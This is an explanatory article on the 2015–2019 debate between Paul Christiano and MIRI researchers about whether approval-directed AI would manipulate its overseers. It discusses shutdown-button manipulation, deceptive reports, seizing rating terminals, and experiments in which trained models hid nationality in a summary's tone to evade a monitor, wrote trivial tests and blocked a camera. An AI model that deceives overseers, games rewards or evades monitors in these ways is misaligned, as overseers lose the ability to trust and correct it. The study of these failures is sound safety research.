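# The 2015–2019 exchange between MIRI researchers and Paul Christiano on whether approval-directed AI would manipulate its overseers

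## The proposals, the people and what was meant by manipulation

Between about 2015 and 2019, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and several people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued in public about how to build AI systems that remain under human control. Christiano proposed systems that choose each action by predicting whether a human would approve of it. His critics, chiefly MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that a capable system of this kind would eventually exploit or manipulate the people who judge it. The exchange took place mostly in blog posts, on a wiki and in long comment threads, and the participants used some central terms, including "corrigibility" and "manipulation", in more than one sense.

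### Choosing actions by approval

Christiano set out his rule on 1 December 2014, in an essay that also appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was an explanatory wiki to which both he and Yudkowsky contributed). He imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) stands for Hugh's considered rating of action a, the rule is

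chosen action = argmaxₐ E[R(a)]

where E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure of, including what Hugh would say. A conventional goal-directed agent maximises E[U(outcome)] instead, where U is a utility function, a numerical score for states of the world. Its designers have to get that score right for every outcome the agent might bring about. Christiano asks only for a person's considered opinion of the next step.

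Much of the proposal's appeal comes from Hugh's ratings being hypothetical. If Arthur had a program that could assign probabilities to ordinary sentences, he would use it to estimate how good Hugh would judge each possible action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh had a few hours to decide. Hugh could be at the beach while this happened. He could also "oversee" thousands of agents, or judge which lines a chess program explores as well as its final move. Christiano said that without help for Hugh, the scheme is limited by whichever of the two is less able, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them.

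The rule can fail if Hugh rates actions carelessly. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggested that Hugh either rate actions by what was sensible given Arthur's knowledge or make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. For illustration, under the second approach, if Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to waiting in either case, Arthur waits.

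Christiano expected the design to fail gently. A bored Hugh who rated actions superficially would get a lackadaisical agent, whereas a mistake in a utility function produces a system with reasons to hide it. He also worried about whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether programmers could define approval by examples alone. He thought the most important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

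### Act-based agents

In a later essay, which Arbital also carried, Christiano placed approval direction in a wider class. He called its members "act-based agents" and credited the name to Yudkowsky. The class has three kinds:

- approval-directed agents, which pick whatever the user would rate highest;
- imitation learners, which do as the user would instruct them;
- narrow value learners, which act on what the user would want from them at that moment.

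Act-based agents all attend to the user's short-term preferences, meaning what the user would want to happen next, even if working that out took long thought. Christiano used a chess move to illustrate the range from short-term to broader preferences. A player may like the look of castling, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, want the win to bring his research team respect, and want to live a fulfilling life. Act-based agents attend to the preferences near the beginning of that list. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what separates a "narrow" preference from a broad one, or at what point along the list errors become dangerous.

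Christiano claimed that act-based agents would tolerate large errors. He argued that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they do not approve of actions that kill them, and that any roughly correct interpretation will lead the agent to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate him. Christiano reported in the comments that Yudkowsky disagreed, because a system that learned to predict humans might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong notion of utility, and kill its users to maximise it. Christiano answered that a human would find this a comically bad prediction of a human, so the remaining question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad or at least uncertain.

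Another commenter, Ryan Carey, raised a different danger. He granted that an agent that samples from the range of things humans ordinarily do might well be safe, but argued that one that searches for the best-scoring action will still run into extreme cases its designers did not foresee. Carey called this edge instantiation, a term from Yudkowsky's circle. His point is harder to answer than the one Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky because it does not require the machine to make a foolish prediction, since a model of the user that is accurate almost everywhere can still be wrong about the action that scores highest.

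### Amplification, distillation and HCH

An agent with only as much foresight as its user needs a wise user. In his essay on act-based agents, Christiano wrote that users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, which he thought was realistic as long as the users could get help from AI themselves. It would be fine, for example, if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that a machine makes in seconds.

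Christiano described one form of that help, capability amplification, in October 2016. A human can consult a weak AI assistant as often as he likes and has far more time than the assistant uses on its own. Christiano suggested a day for the human and a second for the assistant. For example, the assistant may be unable to tell on its own whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but the human can work it out with the assistant's help. He asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

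Distillation follows: the designers train a new, faster assistant to reproduce what the combined group does. They then hand this assistant to the human and repeat the procedure. With H for the human and A[n] for the nth assistant, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The first assistant, A[0], can be a program that does nothing, in which case the first round of amplification is just a human working with whatever other tools are available. In the fuller versions, the human can start many copies of the assistant, which can start and question further copies. At the training step, the amplified group can serve as the overseer and give the new assistant's actions approval ratings.

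HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. In it, a human answers a question with the help of copies of a human, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could run HCH, but it has a short definition in terms of one human's behaviour, so the participants could argue about what the process would do if it were carried out perfectly.

Christiano did not assume that the loop would reach every skill. He imagined a group that has to write a good textbook on general relativity, although each person works for only one day and has never learned calculus. There may not be time for any member to understand the theory, so the group would have to write correct sentences with that understanding spread across many people. He called this a hard problem. A separate dispute arose over whether such a group could also be a safe judge that a hostile message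 or a flawed assistant could not fool.

One can accept approval direction and reject amplification, as Steven Byrnes does in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) ("IDA" stands for iterated distillation and amplification). Byrnes doubts that any of the IDA loop's algorithms would work very well, but thinks the intuition about approval might have some merit. The MIRI side's objections also need to be sorted by target, because some apply to the approval rule, some to the loop, and some to any system produced by machine learning.

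### MIRI's conditions for a corrigible agent

MIRI's researchers had their own account of what a controllable system would look like, and it predates Christiano's essay by some six weeks. Their announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2014), dates from 18 October 2014, and the paper itself went to a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. There Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, required at least four things of a "corrigible" agent:

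1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible too.

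The paper also lists five requirements on a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. Later technical work tends to start from these requirements, as Nayebi (2026) does. The four conditions matter more for the exchange with Christiano, and the second condition matters most.

The argument for singling out manipulation starts with an agent that maximises a utility function U, although its programmers meant it to maximise something else. If they find out, they will change its utility function, which would be a loss as measured by U, so the agent has an incentive to keep them from finding out. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise predicts that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators. Contributors to Arbital defined deception as stopping the programmers from noticing that the agent follows the wrong utility function,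 and manipulation as making them believe that they prefer the wrong one or coercing them into leaving it in place.

Soares and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of manipulation. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let v(a) be the value of action a when nobody presses the button, and let c be the value the agent gets from a shutdown. A manipulative action has a lower v than some ordinary alternative but makes the press less likely. They proved that the agent will prefer the manipulative action whenever c is low enough. For example, suppose an ordinary action is worth 10 with a 50% chance of a press, and a manipulative one is worth 9 with a 10% chance. The expected values are 5 + 0.5c and 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent manipulates whenever c is below 7.75. If c is too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed,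 perhaps by frightening its programmers. They warned that the model does not define manipulation. Some harmless actions fit the description, such as reassuring the programmers by taking extra care over a new subsystem, and many manipulative actions do not.

The MIRI researchers wanted a system with no incentive to manipulate its programmers, rather than one that is penalized for deception. They argued that a penalty would lead the agent to look for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception, and that a program running such a search is dangerous even if its builders expect the search to fail. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* defines corrigible agents as having no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators.

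Christiano wanted something very similar, and in some of his writing he seems to have thought approval direction would produce it, since few overseers would approve of an agent that tricks them. He later used "corrigibility" for a broader disposition to help the overseer stay informed and in control. He and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about whether a machine can be trained to have that disposition.

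### What both sides believed, and where they parted

In January 2017, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, outlined the disagreement. She began with four intuitions that she thought Christiano and MIRI shared. Weak orthogonality is the view that people could build a highly intelligent agent with a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Instrumental convergence is the view that very advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators, more or less whatever their goals. Edge instantiation means that most objectives that naively seem useful have a maximum that is, in her word, "weird" in a way that is bad for human values. Patch resistance means that fixing one particular failure usually leaves the underlying problem in place and leads to further unintended solutions, as with the penalties for deception.

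The list matters because Christiano defended approval direction by arguing that a system could be capable without being a dangerous kind of optimiser, not by denying that powerful optimisers are dangerous.

Taylor described the split as a disagreement about research. MIRI's side wanted "principled" AI. They wanted people to first clear up their confusions about intelligence and extract an idealised algorithm from it. Builders could then explain why a machine did something, much as one can explain why a chess program that looks ahead picks its move. Without such an explanation, they would have little reason to trust the machine. Christiano wanted to take whatever "messy" methods worked, including gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections), and turn them into aligned systems that were nearly as powerful. If that proved impossible, he expected to learn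 a definite reason why.

Taylor found several other beliefs behind Christiano's plan. He thought that technical problems are usually either tractable or impossible for a good reason. He also thought that narrow preferences offered a way around puzzles MIRI was working on, such as finding the correct decision theory. And he thought a human could spend a day checking a decision that took a machine one second, because a good learner needs such checks on only a small fraction of its decisions. Taylor reported that people at MIRI were wary of narrow preferences, mainly because the notion seemed vague and making it precise might bring back the same puzzles. She found all the intuitions at least somewhat compelling.

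Her account is the best single guide to the dispute, but it has some limits. She put "MIRI" in quotation marks because she used it to mean a combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. She had checked the MIRI side's main intuitions with Soares. She mentions conversations with Christiano, but doesn't mention checking his intuitions with him. Manipulation is also not her main subject, although two of the shared intuitions bear directly on it.

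Wei Dai, replying to Taylor, said he was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI on two points. He thought people would need far more help working out what they really value than either side assumed, and he worried in particular about humans having to process potentially adversarial messages from superintelligent machines under time pressure. He also doubted that aligned systems could keep pace with unaligned ones, because a machine with complex human values or a human controller at its core is harder to design and secure.

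### Who spoke from where

Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, Taylor and Abram Demski all worked at MIRI for at least part of the period. Stuart Armstrong, the fourth author of the corrigibility paper, listed his affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Christiano wrote his 2016 work on amplification with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and the introduction to one of his later talks describes him as a researcher at OpenAI. Wei Dai and Alex Zhu belonged to neither group. Dai questioned the proposals from 2014 on. In July 2018 Zhu published questions and answers about Christiano's research agenda, and Yudkowsky, who had published an essay against amplification that May, wrote a long reply.

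The participants wrote on several sites. Christiano wrote mainly on his own blog and copied some essays to Arbital. MIRI ran the Agent Foundations Forum for technical discussion, while LessWrong, a community site on rationality and AI, hosted the early threads and most of the later ones. In 2019, AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano* still described many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise.

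| Date | Author and document | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Soares and colleagues on corrigibility | MIRI's website; workshop in January 2015 |
| December 2014 | Christiano on approval-directed agents | His blog; discussion on LessWrong |
| Before January 2017 | Christiano on act-based agents | His blog; Arbital, with comments |
| October 2016 | Christiano on capability amplification | His blog |
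| January 2017 | Taylor's map of the disagreement | Agent Foundations Forum |
| May 2018 | Yudkowsky's essay against amplification | LessWrong |
| July 2018 | Zhu's questions and answers, with Yudkowsky's reply | LessWrong |
| 2019 | Interview by AI Impacts | AI Impacts' website |

### Three senses of manipulation

In this exchange, "manipulation" means any influence on the overseer that bypasses or exploits their judgement. The participants often used the word without saying how the influence comes about, and some of their disagreements look different once that is specified. The classification below is editorial; none of the participants proposed it.

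Manipulation is planned when the agent represents the overseer's judgement as something it can change and acts to change it. The agent in the shutdown model does this when it gives up some value to talk its programmers out of pressing the button. MIRI's 2015 conditions mainly address planned manipulation.

Manipulation is selected when a search for whatever the overseer rates highly finds something that exploits a weakness in his judgement, though nothing in the system aimed at that weakness. Soares and colleagues cite an example without a human judge. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, and one of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. No part of the search planned this. Similarly, a search through a million draft reports for the one an overseer likes best could return a report whose phrasing hides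 its worst flaw.

Manipulation is accidental when the influence comes from neither a plan nor selection for approval. Christiano raised such a case in 2014, involving the rating process itself. He wrote that an overseer who thinks about a question for a very long time may end up with different priorities. The overseer may care less about the real world, for example, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. His ratings then steer the agent according to his new priorities.

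## Rating an action before it happens instead of after

Approval direction guards against planned manipulation mainly by having the overseer rate each action before the agent takes it, based on his current opinions. If the proposed action is to brainwash him, he has not yet been brainwashed when he rates it, so he rates it low. An agent that instead maximises the rating it will receive afterwards has a reason to brainwash him, because he will then approve of what it did.

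*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar incentive in an agent that learns its values from its programmer. The agent can predict the answer to "Should I do action A?" before asking. If its current values favour A and it expects a no, it may avoid the question or word it to get a different answer. Christiano's rule is meant to remove this incentive. In the version in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that the operator would consider good upon reflection, so its choice does not depend on an answer that it could influence beforehand.

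### An honest report and a deceptive one

Suppose Arthur is running a software project for Hugh and it is three weeks late. Arthur can report the delay or send a report that hides it. The ratings below are invented.

| Action | Hugh's rating before, knowing about the delay | Hugh's rating after reading the report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Deceptive report | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Hugh's rating of the honest report drops from 0.8 before the agent sends it to 0.6 afterward, because he likes the idea of hearing the truth more than actually hearing it. His rating of the deceptive report rises from 0.1 to 0.9 because by then he believes it. An agent that goes by the first column therefore sends the honest report, while one that goes by the second sends the deceptive report.

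The risk of getting caught can change the second agent's choice, but it isn't part of the first agent's calculation. If Hugh discovers the deception with probability p and then gives a rating of 0, the deceptive report has an expected later rating of 0.9(1 − p), which is more than 0.6 whenever p is below one third. The second agent is honest only while Hugh is fairly good at catching it, and it will stop being honest if it gets good enough at hiding things.

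The first column depends on Hugh knowing that the project is late when he judges the deceptive report. If he judged it from its text alone, he would give it 0.9 beforehand too, and the timing would make no difference. Judging early keeps the action from changing Hugh's mind, but it doesn't help with plans whose harm he cannot see in advance, which is a separate objection.

### Easy and hard wireheading

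Abram Demski discussed this defence as part of the wider problem of wireheading in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent wireheads when it takes control of the signal meant to measure how well it is doing. Demski distinguished three kinds of agent.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will get and acts to maximize it, so it has an incentive to hack whatever system supplies the reward. Demski called this the "easy problem of wireheading". An observation-utility agent avoids this problem by scoring plans with its current utility function, without predicting what that function will output later. If a plan involves rewriting the function so that it always returns the maximum, the current function gives that plan a poor score.

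This works only if the function is sound. Somebody has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and Demski thought that an agent could usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. He called this the "hard problem of wireheading". Approval-directed agents, the third kind, maximise a person's approval of individual actions and do not plan to maximise approval overall. According to Demski, observation-utility agents avoid the easy problem by putting the reward function inside the optimisation loop, and approval-directed agents avoid the hard one by putting humans there.

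Demski thought it would be difficult to trust the learned model of human evaluation, and to make such a system competitive with systems that plan ahead, given the obvious advantages of planning.

Byrnes's essay for IDA skeptics explains why each is serious. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and Byrnes estimates that a useful AI system would need billions or trillions of such evaluations. No human could supply that many, and the plans would be written in terms of a world model that humans cannot read. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and someone has to specify what happens when the substitute and the real person disagree. Byrnes also turns Demski's worry about planning into one about knowledge. If the system is inventing nanotechnology and considers a plan that uses an exotic physical effect its supervisor has never heard of, an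 accurate imitation of the supervisor will be unable to judge whether the plan is good.

Demski's discussion of a related problem shows how a learned substitute could go wrong without anyone noticing. He imagines using labelled examples to teach a system to build bridges. The builders want it to learn what a bridge is, but the hypothesis "whatever humans labelled as bridge-building in the training examples" fits at least as well. No further example can rule that hypothesis out, because doing so would require labelling the same case both ways. Demski called the analogy with approval fairly messy, but it carries over easily. A model trained on Hugh's recorded ratings may learn what Hugh thinks or what somebody will enter in the record, and these are the same until the agent has a chance to interfere with the record.

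### A prophecy that fulfils itself

That difference was already at issue in the LessWrong comments on Christiano's 2014 essay. Christiano had described several ways of building Arthur, and was least comfortable with the one in which Arthur learns what approval means only from examples. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any past or present time, and Arthur picks the action for which he predicts the highest entry. Christiano acknowledged that a clever enough Arthur would eventually work out that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh later types in, but claimed that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate those judgements.

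Wei Dai disputed this. He thought this Arthur was much like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward, but planning only one step ahead. Such an agent could learn that taking over the input terminal earns the maximum rating. Dai also suggested that Arthur might show Hugh an argument that would "mindhack" anyone who read it into adopting alien values and approving of Arthur.

Christiano answered that an action can affect a rating by being better or worse, or by changing how Hugh rates everything. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only the first. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh rates action Y 0.1 above X whether or not X has happened. Arthur does Y because Hugh rates it above X, while one-step AIXI does X because that earns a rating 0.1 higher than Y would.

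For the mindhack he needed four numbers: the ratings that Hugh would give to doing nothing and to hacking him, and the ratings that a hacked Hugh would give to the same two actions. Say Hugh gives 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to the hack, while hacked Hugh gives 0.1 and 1. One-step AIXI compares 0.9, the rating for doing nothing from an intact Hugh, with 1, the rating for the hack from a hacked one, and it hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability h that the person who enters the ratings will be a hacked Hugh, and he uses the same h for both actions:

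doing nothing: 0.9(1 − h) + 0.1h = 0.9 − 0.8h

hacking: 0.1(1 − h) + 1h = 0.1 + 0.9h

(Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities, evidently by mistake.) Hacking scores higher when h is above about 0.47. But h depends on what Arthur is going to do, so either expectation confirms itself. If he expects to leave Hugh alone, h is near 0 and leaving Hugh alone scores best, while if he expects to hack Hugh, h is near 1 and hacking scores best.

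Christiano had described a version of the same problem that arises over time. Since Hugh can enter ratings for past actions, Arthur might predict that a future Arthur will escape, seize the terminal and give high ratings to whatever helped him escape. If Arthur expects this, he will act now to earn those future ratings, and so help bring the escape about. Christiano said that Arthur has no intrinsic incentive to take over, but that the belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wrote that it was hard to know whether this would happen, and that the outcome seemed to depend on lower-level parts of the agent. An outsider could exploit the same weakness by displacing Hugh and then approving every action that had helped to displace him.

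Christiano limited this concession to the version that learns from examples, which he agreed was much weaker than the others. He relied less on the argument about the four numbers than on keeping the set of available actions small enough that one-step attacks are unlikely, and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

The second protection addresses the cause of the problem, because the hack cannot change Hugh in a world where it never happens, and the rating comes from that world. However, the agent still has to learn this definition of a rating. As long as nobody has tampered with the ratings, "what Hugh would say if this did not happen" and "what somebody will enter" give the same answers, so Demski's bridge problem arises again here.

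### How much fits into one action

For the other protection, Christiano suggested making actions too small to contain an entire plan for seizing control. He wrote that if Hugh rates whole plans, the problem comes back in an easier form, since people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions.

Christiano wrote this in reply to Dai, who had pointed out that what counts as a single step depends on the model Arthur has learned, which may not be the one his builders intended. In Dai's example, Arthur immediately cuts his connection to the rating terminal, then takes as long as he likes to gain access to it and enter a maximum rating. However long this takes, it may count as a single step in Arthur's model, because no new rating arrives until it is over.

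Another commenter thought Christiano had moved the whole difficulty into the word "action", because people do not approve of actions as such. If Arthur says he wants to move his foot a few inches, Hugh can think about it for hours without learning whether it is the first step in walking across the room to release a dangerous nanotechnology. Christiano replied that one could treat each bit sent to a motor as an action, and that he wanted to apply the idea to actions of every size. He agreed that Hugh has to reason about how well an action serves his goals. This clarifies his answer, but it also means that the safety of even very small actions depends on how well Hugh understands what they are for.

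Christiano's general view was that if Hugh is coherent, steps that he rates highly lead to overall behaviour that he would approve of. If he is not, a chain of approved steps could add up to manipulation. Suppose Arthur writes Hugh a weekly summary, and each week Hugh is happy for it to be slightly more encouraging than the last. After a year Hugh has a false picture of his own affairs, although he approved every change. The approval rule gives Arthur no reason to aim for this, since he is not rewarded in week one for what becomes possible in week fifty. But by week fifty, forty-nine earlier summaries have shaped Hugh's judgment, and the rule protects him only to the extent that his judgment is still sound.

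A single approved action can also cause harm if it changes who judges later actions. Christiano saw it as an advantage that an approval-directed agent can replace its overseer if the current overseer approves. A later commenter pointed out that a manipulator would then need to persuade the overseer only once, to give up the role, which is much easier than influencing each of the overseer's decisions.

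LessWrong republished the essay in November 2018, and one reader there imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh exactly. It shows a virtual Hugh a description of each possible course of action and takes the one he likes best. The reader said this would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Another commenter replied that this would happen only if the computer searched over whole sequences, since a search over individual actions looks for individual actions that lead Hugh to approve. He added that the winning sequence would do its harm when the machine described it to Hugh, and not necessarily when the machine carried it out. Rating a plan beforehand therefore doesn't fully protect against manipulation, because the description shown to the rater can itself be manipulative. Small actions help here as well, since it is harder to fit a mind-altering description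 into a single small step.

### An experiment on single steps

More than ten years after Christiano's essay, a team at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea on trained systems in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper names Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target. Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner, summarised the method as myopically optimising actions according to a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good.

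Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow it. This teaches an agent to prepare the ground early on for a high reward later, including a reward it does not deserve. Farquhar and colleagues called it multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are needed together to get the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. MONA credits an action only with its own reward, which has two parts:

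chosen action = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still take actions that bring benefits later, but only when the overseer expects those benefits.

The team compared the two methods in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used exactly the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed credit back from later steps to earlier ones.

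In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA-trained model scored lower on the measured reward but better on the thorough tests. The team ran each method ten times. They had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show any improvement. They thought this prompting affected its learning in subtle ways.

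The second environment is closer to deceiving an overseer. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide the information in the summary's tone. In two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model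 reached about the best score possible without the forbidden information, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The monitor mattered less than one might think. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. The team suspected the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, less 0.01 for each move, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. The team varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. It did not block the camera with a horizon of one step but learned to with longer horizons. When they added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer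 horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons in which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

These results support Christiano on chains of steps, at least in environments with two steps or a few boxes, but they do not show that single steps are safe. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, but still has one to control the approval for its present action, for example by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. The agent in Christiano's proposal acts on a hypothetical rating, whereas a MONA rater sees an actual action and responds to it, so a sufficiently persuasive action can still earn a rating it does not deserve.

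Their advice on step size is close to Christiano's from 2014. Each step should be safely smaller than any that would let the agent do unacceptable damage at once. They warn that this might be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. One natural unit they mention is a single turn of dialogue, which is still large enough for Dai's mindhacking argument to apply.

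MONA also has the drawback that Demski worried about. The team's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An agent that depends on human foresight would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because this drawback still outweighed the benefits.

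### Ratings learned from past results

MONA requires that approval not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which it does. In the loan task, they had a separate frozen model decide on the loan using the trained model's summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could not coordinate with its own later self, but it soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone. Reward hacking returned even though the optimisation was still limited to one step.

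They arranged ways of producing approval on a scale from safe to unsafe. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself and approves actions that would help him do it that way. Their main experiments used the next method on the scale, in which he estimates how useful an action is without seeing what the agent does next. At the unsafe end, he waits for the outcome and reports it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

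Christiano and Dai had discussed a subtler version of this in 2019, in comments beneath an essay by Christiano on designing rewards. Christiano's example was an AI system that protects a computer network. If the owner rewards it whenever it looks as though nobody attacked, the system will search for actions that leave that impression, such as disabling whatever would have detected an attack. Dai was puzzled, because he had assumed that the overseer would reward only actions whose good consequences he could himself foresee. This is the defence of judging actions before they happen, and an overseer who followed it would not reward the system just because no attack was apparent.

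Christiano replied that an overseer who kept to it strictly would get a weaker system than his competitors, because he would refuse to approve of actions that work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. Christiano thought such regularities might be very important to intelligent behaviour. But if the overseer approves of these actions because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past", the same risks "can appear even in approval-directed agents with no hindsight".

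In the network example, suppose the overseer tries many security measures over a year, and one of them happens to confuse his attack detector. His records show no attacks while that measure was in place, so he concludes that it works. When the agent later proposes something similar, he sincerely rates it highly before it happens, because the outcomes of earlier actions have shaped his judgement. The agent searches for actions that score well by that judgement. In the previous section's terms, this manipulation is selected, and nothing in the system has to plan it.

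Dai gave the misled detector as his own example and drew a different lesson from it, which was that a person making all the decisions without an AI could make the same mistake. Christiano had said earlier that someone who makes sophisticated decisions understands why they work, unless he is lucky or runs a very powerful search. Dai thought this no longer held if the overseer also relies on what has worked before, and he seems to be right. An AI agent adds the search. A system that looks through millions of measures for the one with the best expected rating is much more likely to find one that blinds the detector than a person who tries a few. Christiano's answer was to give the overseer more insight into what the agent knows, which he regarded as an unsolved problem.

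Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a first attempt at replacing exact approval with learned approval. Using data the MONA team had released for a neural network version of the task, he confirmed that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. He then trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In his best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

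This is not evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. He also pointed out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot does illustrate Demski's first difficulty, because the method worked almost perfectly with an ideal judge and poorly with a learned one.

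### Pride as a model of approval

Byrnes thinks human pride is an example of a learned judge that already works. He imagines Alex, who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick might well impress Hugh later, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate part of the brain's reward system, which he calls "Approval Reward".

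The example shows the difference between the two kinds of agent in the table above. Alex might be honest only because he fears getting caught, which is how the agent that goes by later ratings behaves when p is high. One commenter suspected something like this, and noted that a deceived Hugh would turn against Alex if the truth came out. Another thought that people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy mainly want approval from actual humans, not imagined ones. Byrnes replied to the latter that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. If that is true, early judgement can operate in a capable mind without amplification, though Byrnes grants that other motives may outweigh it.

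He says that he has no plan for building safe AI from this idea and does not know whether it solves Demski's two difficulties. The commenter who had brought up philosophy also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Checking with the real Hugh from time to time might correct it, but an agent that cared about his answers would then have a reason to influence them, which is the incentive that judging actions in advance was supposed to remove.

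## Whether a search for approval finds the overseer's mistakes

Judging an action in advance does not help if the overseer cannot see what is wrong with it. If a few harmful actions would look excellent to him, an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected rating will favour them, even though it has no plan to deceive anyone.

Stuart Armstrong had described the danger in 2014 with a thought experiment, inspired by an early proposal of Christiano's, in which people choose a future world by inspecting candidates. He first imagined a hostile superintelligence that designs a terrible world to pass their inspection. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, he then removed the superintelligence from the scenario. An unconstrained search through all possible worlds would eventually reach such worlds anyway, and the inspectors would mistake them for good ones.

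An agent that compares more plans is more likely to find one that exploits the overseer's mistakes. Suppose one plan in 100,000 would trick the overseer into giving it the top rating. An agent that compares ten plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that compares a million has a 99.995% chance. Ordinary errors of judgement are less dangerous. If the plans' real quality and the overseer's errors are both normally distributed, and the errors have half the standard deviation, about four fifths of the top-rated plan's advantage will be real, however many plans the agent compares. The argument against approval direction therefore depends on rare, very large mistakes, which Yudkowsky expected a powerful optimiser to find.

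### Genies and sovereigns

He and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The article uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A genie follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with bounded effort. A sovereign pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

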